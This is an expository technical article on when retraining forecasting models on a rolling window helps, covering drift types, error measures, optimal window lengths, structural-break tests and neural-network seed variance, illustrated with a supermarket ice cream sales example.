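# Retraining forecasting models on a rolling window when the forecast system is stable

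## What retraining changes and what it means for a system to be stable

A forecasting model turns recent observations into a prediction using parameters, which are numbers estimated from past data during training. Retraining means estimating those parameters again on updated data. Many organisations retrain every night or every week, often on a rolling window, which is a fixed-length training set that drops its oldest observation whenever it adds a new one. They retrain in case the system behind the data has changed since the last training.

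Suppose a supermarket forecasts the next day's ice cream sales. On the evening of 31 December 2024, its analysts train a model on the 731 days of 2023 and 2024 and make two copies. They retrain one copy every night on the latest 731 days. They leave the other as a frozen model, whose parameters stay fixed although it still receives each day's new sales, prices and weather. Six months later, the two copies have almost the same average error. The analysts want to know whether the nightly retraining was useful, and whether the similar errors show that the ice cream market did not change.

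Retraining lowers the error if the relation between the model's inputs and sales has changed, or if the first training set was too small and the new one is larger. If nothing has changed and the window keeps its length, each nightly retraining replaces an old day with a new one that is about equally informative, so the expected error stays roughly the same. A very short window can increase the error, because parameters estimated from few observations are noisy. The tie does not prove that the market is stable, because it might also result from a small change, a short test, or a change already reflected in the frozen copy's inputs.

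### New inputs, new parameters, new model

"Updating a model" can mean several things, and a formula keeps them apart. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, write a forecast as

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = g(\mathcal{X}_t, \theta)$$

where $\mathcal{X}_t$ is everything available to the model at time $t$, $\theta$ the parameters, $g$ the kind of function, and $h$ the horizon, the number of steps ahead.

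Every evening that day's sales join the inputs $\mathcal{X}_t$, so the forecast changes even though $\theta$ stays fixed. Tashman (2000), who analysed how forecasters test their methods on unseen data, calls this updating, and calls re-estimating $\theta$ recalibration. Only recalibration counts as retraining. The distinction can seem less clear for a recurrent neural network, which has to step through the series to build the internal state it carries from one time step to the next. The network is still frozen while this state changes, because its weights stay fixed.

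Retraining changes $\theta$. If the supermarket's model adds 8 portions for each extra degree of temperature, retraining overnight might change that to 7.9. Hewamalage and colleagues use "recalibration" for both training from scratch and incremental learning, which continues from the existing weights.

Sometimes $g$ changes as well. In *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, Katz (2026) notes that a routine refresh often combines two separate operations, estimating the parameters and selecting the model form. In exponential smoothing, a family of methods that weight recent observations more heavily, the form determines whether the model has a trend or a seasonal component, and the parameters determine how fast each component reacts. Katz therefore lists three options at each review: leave the forecast engine alone, refresh the parameters under the existing form, or select the form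 again. Hyperparameters, which the analyst sets before training, such as the size of the trees in a random forest, count as part of the form here. If a comparison changes the form and parameters together, we can't tell which of them changed the error.

### Windows, retraining intervals and model age

The alternative to a rolling window is an expanding window, which keeps all past observations as new ones are added. The retraining interval is the number of new observations between retrainings. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, writes it as $r$. The model is retrained after every observation if $r = 1$, but if $r$ is as long as the whole test period, it is not retrained during that period. Model age is the time since the end of the model's training data.

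Suppose it is the evening of 30 June 2025 and the supermarket needs a forecast for 1 July. With two more copies for comparison, the data behind each one look like this:

| Copy | Training data | Days | Model age | Newest input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1 Jan 2023 to 31 Dec 2024 | 731 | 181 days | 30 June 2025 |
| Nightly retraining, rolling window | 1 July 2023 to 30 June 2025 | 731 | 0 days | 30 June 2025 |
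| Retraining every 7 days, rolling window | 25 June 2023 to 24 June 2025 | 731 | 6 days | 30 June 2025 |
| Nightly retraining, expanding window | 1 Jan 2023 to 30 June 2025 | 912 | 0 days | 30 June 2025 |

The last column is the same in every row, so all the copies have the same access to recent sales. The frozen copy and the nightly rolling copy share 550 of their 731 training days, about three quarters, so their parameters should be similar after six months even if something did change in the spring. Their training sets overlap until 1 January 2027.

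A shorter rolling window replaces its data sooner. In *Forecasting electricity prices with machine learning*, Naumzik and Feuerriegel (2020) trained their models on four weeks of hourly prices and moved the window forward one day at a time, so none of the original data remained after four weeks. They chose this length to have enough data without including observations from other seasons, which is the usual trade-off in choosing a window.

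The choice of window matters more for some methods than for others. Hewamalage and colleagues expect it to make little difference for exponential smoothing, which gives the distant past hardly any weight. They think dropping old data could help purely autoregressive machine-learning models, which predict a series from its own recent values, because these models give every training example the same weight, however old. For short series, they favour the expanding window.

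Models can be retrained at fixed intervals or when a drift detector signals that the data have changed. Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues (2024) call these blind and informed retraining in *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*. They study software that flags abnormal behaviour in IT systems, but the reasoning also applies to forecasting. They show two series of internet traffic, only one of which changes its behaviour after the training period, and argue that blind retraining on the unchanged series may cost money without much improvement. Informed retraining is a form of triggered retraining, a term that also covers decision rules based on cost.

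### Rolling-origin evaluation

The forecast origin is the last data point available when the model makes its forecast. A fixed-origin test uses only one origin, so analysts might forecast all of the next six months from 31 December 2024. In a rolling-origin evaluation, they forecast from 31 December, compare the forecast with what happened, move the origin to 1 January, forecast again, and average the errors at the end. Researchers who study data streams call this procedure prequential evaluation.

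Any comparison of a frozen and a retrained model needs rolling origins. With a fixed origin, the frozen model would lack recent inputs as well as updated parameters, and a forecast for late June would be made six months ahead. Hewamalage and colleagues warn about mixing horizons in this way, because features that help one step ahead may be irrelevant 400 steps ahead.

Rolling the origin does not require retraining, but the two are often combined. Zanotti's general description of the procedure includes retraining after every shift of the origin. Some forecasting libraries also retrain by default. In the Python library Darts, the backtest function documented on the *Fast Fourier Transform* reference page retrains at every step, on an expanding window unless the user sets a training length. The user can also switch retraining off, ask for it every so many steps, or supply a condition. In sktime,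 another Python library, *ForecastingGridSearchCV* uses the "refit" strategy by default, with "update" and "no-update_params" as alternatives. The example in Nixtla's *cross validation* guide instead trains the model once and uses it over many test windows, retraining at each window only when the user sets refit=True.

A backtest that retrains at every origin measures how well the retrained models forecast. It cannot show what retraining contributed, because it includes no model left unchanged for comparison. To measure that contribution, analysts must run the same origins and horizons twice, once with retraining and once without. Tashman recommended recalibrating coefficients to make out-of-sample tests more efficient and reliable, but that recommendation is not evidence that recalibration lowers the error.

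The common argument for the default is that the latest model has used all the data up to that moment. Zanotti gives this as the reason continuous retraining should in theory be the most accurate option. The argument makes sense in that study because the training set was an expanding window. It does not apply to a rolling window, where the retrained model has newer data than the frozen one but no more of it. Newer data is better only if the age of an observation matters, which depends on whether the system is stable.

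### Stationary series and stable systems

A series is stationary in the strong sense if the joint distribution of any run of consecutive values is the same wherever the run starts. In symbols, for every shift $\tau$ and every length $n$,

$$F(y_{t+\tau}, \dots, y_{t+n+\tau}) = F(y_t, \dots, y_{t+n}).$$

Pure noise around a constant level is stationary, but a series with a trend or a seasonal pattern is not, because its level depends on the date. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, gives the example of Google's share price in 2015, which was not stationary, although its daily changes appeared to be.

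A stable system is something else. It is one in which the relation between the forecaster's inputs and the target does not change over the period studied. The series itself may wander a long way. The simplest case is the random walk,

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is noise with mean zero and constant variance $\sigma^2$. Counted from a known starting value, the variance of $y_t$ after $t$ steps is $t\sigma^2$, which grows without limit, so the series is not stationary. Yet the distribution of tomorrow's value given today's is always the same: today's value plus the same noise. Adding a constant, $y_t = c + y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, gives a trend, and $y_t = y_{t-m} + \varepsilon_t$ gives a seasonal pattern of period $m$. In each case the series moves and the rule stays put, so an analyst who has the rule right in 2023 has no reason to estimate it again in 2025.

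Whether a system is stable depends on the model's inputs. Suppose ice cream sales on Mondays start at 200 portions in January 2023 and grow by one portion a week. The system is stable for a model that predicts last Monday's sales plus one, because that relationship doesn't change. If the model's only input is the day of the week, the system is unstable, because expected Monday sales keep rising. Trained on 2023 and 2024, this second model will predict the average of about 252 even after actual sales have passed 300, so it needs retraining and the first does not.

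Even when a relation is stable, a frozen model may not have captured it. Hewamalage and colleagues show machine-learning models failing on a series that keeps rising, because models trained on the raw values could hardly predict anything outside the range of their training data. The rule had not changed, but the models had fitted it only over a limited range.

### Kinds of drift

Machine-learning researchers describe change in terms of the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and target $y$, which splits into two factors:

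$$p_t(x, y) = p_t(x)\, p_t(y \mid x).$$

Concept drift is any change over time in the joint distribution. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, define a process as having drift if there is a positive probability that the distributions at two randomly chosen times differ. They prove that this is equivalent to statistical dependence between data and time.

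Real drift changes $p_t(y \mid x)$, the distribution of the target given the inputs. The supermarket has real drift if a rival opens across the street and a price cut that used to add 50 portions now adds 20. Input shift changes only $p_t(x)$, the distribution of the inputs. A hot summer brings more days at 32 degrees, but the supermarket sells as much on each of those days as it always did at that temperature. A stable system has no real drift but may have input shift.

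Many authors call input shift "virtual drift", but usage varies. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) requires $p(y \mid x)$ to stay the same, while Hinder and colleagues apply the term to any change in $p(x)$, even if $p(y \mid x)$ also changes. Under the looser definition, the categories can overlap, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes. The difference matters in practice because an alarm about "drift" in the ice cream data may only reflect the arrival of July.

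Drifts also differ in how they unfold over time. In an abrupt drift, the new distribution replaces the old one at a single moment, as when the rival opens. Econometricians call a change in a model's true parameters at one point in time a structural break. In a gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a while, and observations come more and more often from the new one, as might happen when customers switch one by one to home delivery. Some authors reserve "incremental" for drift in which the distribution itself changes smoothly, such as a slow change of taste. In a recurring drift, an old distribution returns, often with the seasons.

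After an abrupt change, a 731-day rolling window still contains some outdated days for two years. When changes recur, a short window may have already dropped the last period with conditions like the present ones. For example, a four-week window in early June contains no summer data. Giving the model the season as an input can turn recurring drift into a stable relation, provided the window is long enough to include the relevant seasons.

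### Measuring the error

The basic measure is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between outcomes and forecasts:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2.$$

The mean absolute error (MAE) averages the sizes of the gaps without squaring them. With errors of 10 and 30 portions on two days, the MAE is 20 and the MSE is 500, of which the worse day contributes 450. Forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes minimises the MSE, while forecasting the median minimises the MAE. For a product that sells nothing on most days, the median is zero, so a forecaster could do well on MAE by always predicting zero. Retail studies often prefer squared errors for this reason.

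Neither measure allows a fair average over products that sell in tens and products that sell in thousands. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing by the error of a naive forecast, one that repeats the last observed value, over the training data. Their mean absolute scaled error (MASE) has a simple reading: a value of 2 means that the forecast errors are on average about twice as large as the naive method's one-step errors in training. The squared version, the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), is the square root of a ratio of two mean squared errors:

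$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{forecast}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{naive}}}}.$$

The numerator is the model's MSE over the test period. The denominator is the average of $(y_t - y_{t-s})^2$ over the training series, where $s$ is the lag of the naive forecast (1 for yesterday's value, 7 for the same weekday last week). The denominator must be the same for both copies, because identical forecasts could receive different scores if each copy used its own training window.

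Some studies also score forecasts of quantiles, such as the stock level that should cover demand on 90 percent of days. The quantile loss multiplies the forecast error by $q$ when the outcome is above the forecast and by $1-q$ when it is below, ignoring the error's sign. For $q = 0.9$ and a forecast of 250 portions, the loss is 18 if sales are 270 and 2 if sales are 230. The scaled version divides the loss by the naive method's mean absolute error in training, and the multi-quantile loss averages over several values of $q$.

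With any of these measures, the loss difference is the frozen model's error minus the retrained model's error on the same forecast. If the supermarket sells 240 portions on a day when the frozen model predicted 228 and the retrained model predicted 231, the squared errors are 144 and 81. The loss difference is 63, which favours retraining on that day.

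## How retraining changes the expected forecast error

Retraining cut the squared error from 144 to 81 on that one day, but a single day's result is mostly luck. The expected error, averaged over many possible days and training sets, is the sum of the noise variance $s^2$, which comes from the part of daily sales that no model with these inputs could predict, and the excess error, which comes from imperfect parameters. Retraining can change only the excess error. If the noise in daily ice cream sales has a standard deviation of 20 portions, then $s^2 = 400$, and even a model with perfect parameters has a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 20 portions.

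Parameter estimates can be inaccurate because they come from a limited number of noisy observations, or because the true values have changed since. A longer window reduces the error from noise but usually increases the error from outdated data.

### A stable system

Take a linear model with $k$ parameters, $y = x'\beta + \varepsilon$, fitted by least squares on $w$ observations. Its error on a new day is

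$$y - x'\hat\beta = \varepsilon + x'(\beta - \hat\beta).$$

The new day's noise played no part in the training, so the two terms are independent and their variances add. The variance of the second term is $s^2\, x'(X'X)^{-1}x$, where $X$ is the table of training inputs. If the new inputs resemble the old ones, this averages about $s^2 k/w$. The expected squared error is therefore

$$s^2\left(1 + \frac{k}{w}\right).$$

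Each parameter adds $s^2/w$ to the expected squared forecast error. The formula also holds approximately for models that use past values of the target. In *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, Pesaran and Timmermann (2003) quote $s^2(1 + 2/T)$ for a model trained on $T$ observations with two parameters, an intercept and a coefficient on one lagged value.

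Suppose the supermarket's model has 20 parameters:

| Training window | Excess error, % of $s^2$ | RMSE in portions |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 5.5 | 20.54 |
| 730 days | 2.7 | 20.27 |
| 1,095 days | 1.8 | 20.18 |

The formula for expected excess error does not include the model's age. A model trained tonight on the latest 730 days has an expected excess error of 2.7% of $s^2$. A year from now, the expected excess error will be the same whether the analysts keep that model or retrain it on the latest 730 days. So the expected gain from rolling retraining is zero, however often they do it.

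An expanding window does a little better. After a year it holds 1,095 days of data, and its excess error has fallen to 1.8%. Averaged over that year, the gain over the frozen copy is only about 0.5% of $s^2$, and each further year of data reduces the error by less than the one before. Retraining on only the latest 365 days doubles the excess error.

Even when the expected gain is zero, the two copies can score differently, because the frozen copy keeps whatever estimates it happened to get. With normally distributed noise, the excess error of a single set of estimates has a standard deviation of $s^2\sqrt{2k}/w$, which is 0.9% of $s^2$ here. A frozen copy can be about one percent better or worse than a typical retrained copy for as long as it stays in use, even though the system hasn't changed.

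The formula underestimates the excess error when $w$ is not much larger than $k$. For normally distributed inputs with mean zero, the exact excess error is $s^2 k/(w-k-1)$. With 20 parameters and a 28-day window, that is $20s^2/7$, almost three times the noise variance. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, suggest a minimum window of at least two to three times the number of parameters. This minimum is low, since the supermarket's excess error would still be about half of $s^2$ at 60 days.

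Retraining leaves the expected error unchanged only if the inputs also stay similar. Suppose the frozen model was trained on two cool summers and the third is hot. It estimated the effect of temperature from few hot days, and an error in that estimate affects the forecast most when the temperature is far from the training average. A retrained model soon has some hot days in its window and can estimate the effect more precisely. A shift in the inputs can therefore make retraining slightly useful even when the system is stable. Seasonal changes have the same effect with a window of 100 days, but hardly any with a window of two years.

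### A slowly drifting system

Now suppose the true mean level of sales follows a random walk, with daily steps of variance $q$. The simplest model has one parameter, its estimate of that mean, and forecasts tomorrow's sales as the average of the last $w$ days. It has no other inputs, so its forecast changes only when it is retrained.

The window average lags behind the true mean. If the mean took a step after the first $m$ days of the window, those $m$ days still reflect the old level, so the average misses a fraction $m/w$ of the step. Adding up $(m/w)^2$ over all the steps in the window gives about $w/3$. The excess error under daily retraining is therefore approximately

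$$\frac{s^2}{w} + \frac{qw}{3}.$$

The first term falls as the window grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest at

$$w^* = s\sqrt{\frac{3}{q}}.$$

With $q = 0.0003s^2$, the best window is 100 days, and each term contributes 1% of $s^2$. For the supermarket, this means the mean moves by about a third of a portion on a typical day and by 6.6 portions over a typical year.

Each step after training ends also adds $q$ to the expected error, so a model that is $a$ days old has an additional error of $qa$, whatever the length of the window. If the analysts retrain every $r$ days, the model's average age is about $r/2$ and the average increase in error is $qr/2$. This average increase is 0.45% of $s^2$ for monthly retraining and 5.5% for a model frozen for a year.

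| Window | Retraining | Average excess error, % of $s^2$ | RMSE in portions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | daily | 2.0 | 20.20 |
| 100 days | monthly | 2.45 | 20.24 |
| 100 days | none for a year | 7.5 | 20.73 |
| 730 days | daily | 7.4 | 20.73 |
| 730 days | none for a year | 12.9 | 21.25 |

Daily and monthly retraining differ by 0.04 portions in expected error, so they can easily tie in a test even when the system is constantly drifting. A tie would show only that the mean moves little within a month. Comparing with a model frozen for a year is more informative because the extra error from ageing has had time to build up.

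The third and fourth rows are almost equal. Under this drift, an analyst who retrains every night on two years of data does no better than one who trains once on 100 days and uses that model unchanged for a year. Nightly retraining removes the error caused by the model's age, but not the error caused by the lag inside the window. An expanding window has the same problem, and it gets worse as the window grows.

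A rolling window weights every day inside it equally, which is not quite the best way to follow a random walk. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, show that the best weights for a random walk are those of exponential smoothing, where each day's weight is a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the next day's. For $q = 0.0003s^2$ their formula gives $\gamma = 0.983$, so an observation loses half its weight in about 40 days. The excess error is then 1.75% of $s^2$, slightly less than the 2.0% for a rolling window of the best length.

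A random walk often reverses direction. If the mean instead moves steadily in one direction by $d$ per day, the window average lags by about $dw/2$, and the excess error is about $s^2/w + d^2w^2/4$. The best window is $(2s^2/d^2)^{1/3}$. With $d = 0.001s$, or about 7 portions a year, it is 126 days. Freezing that model for a year adds about 6.7% of $s^2$ to the error, while retraining monthly instead of daily adds only about 0.2%. These numbers are close to those for the random walk, so the conclusion about daily and monthly retraining depends little on the kind of slow drift.

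Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, obtain the same power law under weaker assumptions. They estimate a current average from past data and assume only that the average changes by at most $\Delta$ per period. The best window length is proportional to $\Delta^{-2/3}$, so if the drift is eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long.

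### A single break

Many changes are abrupt, as when the rival shop opens. Pesaran and Timmermann show that discarding all data from before a known break, which is the standard advice, can increase the error. The older data bias the estimates towards the old parameters, but they also make the estimates less noisy. If the break is small, the reduction in noise can lower the error by more than the bias raises it.

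Suppose mean sales shift by $\delta$, and the window contains $n_1$ days from before the shift and $n_2$ from after it. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, derive the expected error of the window average. Its excess part is

$$\delta^2\left(\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}\right)^2 + \frac{s^2}{n_1+n_2}.$$

Using only the days after the break removes the first term but raises the second to $s^2/n_2$. The two choices are equally good when

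$$\delta^2 = s^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right).$$

With 400 observations, 100 of them after the break, the threshold is a shift of $\delta = 0.115s$, or 2.3 portions a day for the supermarket. If the shift is smaller, training on all 400 observations gives a lower expected error than training on only the last 100.

The right-hand side of the last equation is also the squared standard error of the difference between the two averages. A break at the threshold therefore equals one standard error, and the analysts would have little chance of telling it apart from noise.

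They are not limited to keeping all the old data or none. The working paper by Pesaran and colleagues contains a formula for the best single window after a break of known size and date. With the same 400 observations it gives:

| Shift in the mean | Excess error, all 400 days | Excess error, latest 100 days | Best window | Excess error, best window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05$s$ | 0.39% | 1.0% | 400 days | 0.39% |
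| 0.115$s$ | 1.0% | 1.0% | 160 days | 0.81% |
| 0.2$s$ | 2.5% | 1.0% | 114 days | 0.94% |
| 0.5$s$ | 14.3% | 1.0% | 102 days | 0.99% |

Discarding old data unnecessarily adds 0.6% of $s^2$ to the expected error in the first row, while keeping it after a shift of half a standard deviation adds more than 13%. An analyst who suspects a large break therefore has good reason to shorten the window, even without being sure. Weighting the data can give a lower expected error than any window. At a shift of $0.115s$, the optimal weight for each day after the break is five times that for each day before it, which lowers the excess error to 0.63%.

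In Pesaran and Timmermann's regression model, the case for keeping more of the old data is stronger when the break is small, when there are few observations since the break, and when noise increased at the break. If sales used to be more predictable than they are now, the old days provide more precise evidence about the parameters than recent days do. If the old days were much noisier, it can be best to drop them even when the break in the parameters was small.

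These results assume that the inputs are unrelated to the noise at every date, which rules out using past values of the series, such as yesterday's sales, as inputs. With such inputs, least-squares estimates are biased in small samples even without a break. Pesaran and Timmermann show in their paper on autoregressive models that old data can reduce this bias, for example when the series has become less persistent. Adding old data then reduces both bias and variance, and the calculation above no longer applies.

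By the same arithmetic, a long rolling window recovers slowly from a break. Suppose mean sales shift permanently on 1 January 2025, the day after the supermarket froze one copy. If both copies forecast with a plain average, the frozen one carries the full squared bias $\delta^2$ from then on. After 181 days, a quarter of the nightly copy's 731-day window is new, and its squared bias has fallen by 43%. The average reduction over the six months is only 23%. For a shift of $0.2s$, or 4 portions a day, the average loss difference is 0.9% of $s^2$, or about 0.4% in RMSE. Even a permanent market change of this size would be hard to detect by comparing the two copies.

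### How large a break has to be

Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, base a test on the trade-off. They test whether the parameters changed enough that a model trained only on data from after the break forecasts better than one trained on all the data. Ordinary break tests are used to check whether the parameters changed at all.

They measure the break by its effect on the forecast, in units of the uncertainty with which the data can reveal it. When the mean shifts, the standardised size is

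$$\zeta^{1/2} = \frac{|\delta|}{s}\sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}},$$

and if the date of the break is known, the critical value is 1, the same threshold as before. In a regression, the shift $\delta$ becomes $x'(\beta_1-\beta_2)$, which depends on the inputs on the day of the forecast. If the rival's arrival has weakened the effect of a price cut, the break is large on a day with a price cut and irrelevant on a day without one. Changes in several coefficients can also cancel out.

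The null hypothesis now allows a break of size 1, so the critical value at the 5% level rises from the usual 3.84 to 7.00. The test rejects only if the estimated change is at least about 2.6 standard errors, instead of 2.0.

The analysts rarely know the date of the break. If their estimate is too late, they discard useful observations, and if it is too early, they keep data from before the break. Boot and Pick find by simulation that having to estimate the date raises the critical size. For a break three quarters of the way through the sample, it rises from 1 to 1.43, which raises the threshold in the example from $0.115s$ to about $0.165s$, or 3.3 portions. For a break 15% of the way through, the critical size is almost 3. Estimates of an early break's date tend to be too late, partly because the search excludes dates near the ends of the sample. Boot and Pick's calculations are for large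 samples, so the figures are approximate for 400 observations.

They then applied the test to 130 monthly series on the US economy and financial markets. For each forecast between July 1970 and October 2015, they fitted autoregressive models to the latest 120 months and checked for a break in the intercept. With one lagged value in the model, the sup-Wald test, a standard test for a break at an unknown date, found a break in 21.9% of the windows. Their own test found one that mattered for forecasting in 10.2%. With six lagged values, the figures were 11.4% and 3.7%. Breaks that mattered for forecasting were therefore two to three times less common than the breaks found by the standard test. Some labour-market series had such breaks in up to 70% of the windows, while prices and stock-market series had hardly any.

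*A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting* (Boot and Pick, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, reports that acting on fewer breaks lowered squared errors by about 5% with one lag and 7% with six, compared with discarding the old data after every break the sup-Wald test found. These averages exclude forecasts for which no test found a break, so the gain over all forecasts would be smaller. *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017), a short article on the research, presents it as a formal explanation for why Stock and Watson (1996) found breaks in many economic series but little benefit from modelling them.

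A statistically significant break is not enough reason to shorten the retraining window. It may still be worth retraining on a window that keeps the old data, because more observations reduce the noise in the estimates.

### Choosing the window length

All the formulas for the best window depend on the speed of the drift or the size and date of the break, which analysts don't know. Estimating these values and inserting them into a formula often works badly. When Pesaran and colleagues used interest rates to forecast economic growth in nine industrial countries, the methods that relied on estimated break dates performed poorly, while exponential smoothing and weights that average over all possible break dates did well.

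Cross-validation can choose a training window without estimating the break. In Pesaran and Timmermann's version, the analyst sets aside the most recent observations, trains the model on windows with different starting points, and picks the window with the lowest error on those observations. They expect this to work when the break is large and clear. When the break is small, the differences in error between windows are mostly noise, so they suggest combining the forecasts from all the windows, weighting them equally or giving more weight to the windows with lower errors.

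Averaging forecasts equally across window lengths raises the error slightly when the series is stable, but can lower it much more when the mean has shifted. Pesaran and Pick calculate the effect for 100 observations of a series whose mean may have shifted. If there was no shift, averaging over all window lengths above a minimum raises the squared error by 0.5% to 0.9% of $s^2$ compared with using all the data. After a shift of one standard deviation 20 observations ago, it lowers the error by 28% to 39% of $s^2$, depending on the minimum length. Averaging still gives old data some weight after a large break, so an analyst who knows the break's date can do better. On weekly returns of 20 stock-index futures, averaging had the lowest error overall, but many of the differences were not statistically significant.

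Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, designed a method for choosing the rolling window when parameters change smoothly. They first test whether the parameters are constant, and if the test does not reject this, they use the whole sample. Otherwise, they estimate the current parameters with a regression on recent data that lets each parameter follow a straight line over time, and use the values at the end of the line. They then choose the window whose forecast is closest to the forecast from these estimates. The method allows lagged inputs and horizons of several steps. In forecasts for the United States, it helped more with output growth than with inflation, where the parameters varied less.

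They also prove that the best window grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the length of the full sample. This agrees with the rule for steady drift. If a parameter follows the same smooth path over a sample of $T$ observations, it moves by about $1/T$ at each step, and substituting $\Delta = 1/T$ into $\Delta^{-2/3}$ gives $T^{2/3}$. Neither result gives the constant of proportionality, so an analyst can't calculate the window length in days from either one.

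When the system is stable, a rule that always picks the window with the best recent score will sometimes choose a short one by chance, which makes the estimates noisier. The first step of this procedure limits this risk by starting from the full sample and shortening it only if a constancy test finds evidence of change. But the test can miss slow drift, and then the window stays too long.

Han and colleagues compare windows similarly, using only the losses, so their method works for any type of model. For each candidate window, they compare the average loss with the averages over shorter windows and count any difference beyond what noise would explain as bias. They choose the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and noise, and prove that it does nearly as well as the best window chosen with knowledge of the drift. The method selects how much past data to use when evaluating a model.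 It can also help to choose a training window, because models trained on windows of different lengths can be compared on those data.

### Trees and neural networks

The central result for stable systems is that if the joint distribution of inputs and target doesn't change, training in the same way on an old and a new window of equal length produces equally good models on average. This holds for any training method, including nonlinear ones such as boosted trees and neural networks.

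The size of the excess error is harder to work out, because $k$ has no exact counterpart in these models. The closest is the number of leaves in a regression tree. If the splits were fixed in advance, each leaf would predict the average of the training days that fall into it, and a tree with 50 leaves would have an excess error of about 50/730 of $s^2$, or 6.8%. In practice, the splits are chosen from the same data, which adds variance. A random forest removes some of this variance by averaging many trees.

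The more finely a model divides its data, the larger a change has to be before dropping old observations is worthwhile. Suppose one leaf of the tree holds the days with a price cut, which make up 40 of the 400 training days, and 10 of those 40 come after the break. The threshold for this leaf is $s\sqrt{1/30 + 1/10} = 0.37s$, about three times the value for the overall mean.

Retraining on an expanding window helps a strongly regularised model less than its number of parameters suggests. Regularisation restrains the parameters to avoid fitting noise, which reduces the variance part of the excess error. If a penalty halves all 20 coefficients of the supermarket's linear model, compared with least squares, this part drops to a quarter, from 2.7% of $s^2$ to 0.7%. The penalty also adds a bias, but in a stable system the bias is the same for the frozen and retrained copies, so it cancels in the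 expected loss difference.

Learning theory supports the same general trade-off. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) gives an error bound for broad classes of models trained on the latest $r$ observations. The first term depends on the complexity of the class and falls as $1/\sqrt{r}$. The second is the largest distance between the current distribution and any earlier one in the window. Without drift, the second term is zero, so a longer window always lowers the bound. The bound covers the worst case, so it cannot be used to calculate percentages like those for the linear model.

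*Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) found a similar pattern when comparing training windows of 100 to 2,000 observations for a neural network that detects anomalies. Before the drift, the window length made little difference, mainly because the network had been pre-trained and did not depend on the window alone. After the drift, the network with the longest window adapted more slowly than the one with the shortest but ended up performing better. The task was not forecasting, so this is only indirect evidence.

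Neural networks also have a source of variance that least squares lacks. A random seed sets the initial weights and the order in which training processes the data, so retraining on identical data with a different seed gives a different model. Klee and Xia (2025), in *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning*, trained four types of network ten times each on two retail sales datasets, changing only the seed. The standard deviation across the ten runs was 3% to 6% of the mean for the median forecast and 7% to 19% at the 90th percentile, depending on the network and dataset. An ensemble of 12 models reduced the median to about 1% or less.

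Variation of this size can be much larger than the effects in this section. If the supermarket's network predicted 250 portions with a spread of 4%, the seed alone would move the forecast by about 10 portions. This variance of 100 is a quarter of $s^2$, compared with 2.7% of $s^2$ for the linear model's 20 parameters. Averaging ten networks with different seeds would cut the variance from the seed to a tenth, a far larger reduction than the supermarket could get from an expanding window.

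The seed affects the overall error less, because its effect averages out over many forecasts, but the effect is still large compared with the gains from retraining. In *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025), the mean squared error over five seeds on one electricity dataset at the longest horizon was 0.468, with a standard deviation of 0.013, or 2.8% of the mean. On weather data, the standard deviation was at most 0.001. For another network, *Hyperbolic Time Series Forecasting with Learnable Decomposition and Manifold Dynamics* (2026) reports spreads of up to 6.5% on air-pollution data. By comparison, the gain from retraining daily instead of monthly in the drift example was less than half a percent.

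The retrained and frozen networks both have this extra variance, so it does not change the expected difference in their loss when the system is stable, but it makes a single comparison less reliable. If one network is retrained every night with a new seed, the effects of good and bad seeds average out over six months, while the frozen network keeps the effect of its one seed. To separate that effect from the effect of newer data, analysts need to train several frozen copies with different seeds and compare their average error with that of the retrained networks.

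## How a frozen model adapts through its inputs

In the previous section's slow-drift example, the model needed retraining because its only parameter was an average of recent sales. The analysts could instead have software recompute that average every evening and pass it to the model as an input. The forecasts would then match those from nightly retraining, but the model itself would not change after the first day. Many forecasting models take recent data as inputs, so they can adapt to some changes in a system while frozen.

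### Lags and rolling averages

A lag is a past value of the series used as an input, such as yesterday's sales. Regressions and tree models often combine lags with rolling averages. Nixtla explains in a tutorial that the update function in its Python library MLForecast adds new observations to the stored history and recomputes the lags, rolling statistics and date features, while the model's parameters stay fixed.

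Suppose the supermarket sells exactly 200 portions a day until a campsite opens nearby and sales rise permanently by 50%, to 300. The forecaster predicts the mean of the last seven days:

| Day after the rise | Days at the new level in the mean | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 214.3 | 85.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 228.6 | 71.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 242.9 | 57.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 257.1 | 42.9 |
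| 6 | 5 | 271.4 | 28.6 |
| 7 | 6 | 285.7 | 14.3 |
| 8 | 7 | 300.0 | 0.0 |

Each day with 300 portions sold replaces a day with 200, which raises the mean by 14.3 portions. The rule has no estimated parameters, so a retrained copy would make the same errors as the frozen one, even though sales had risen by half.

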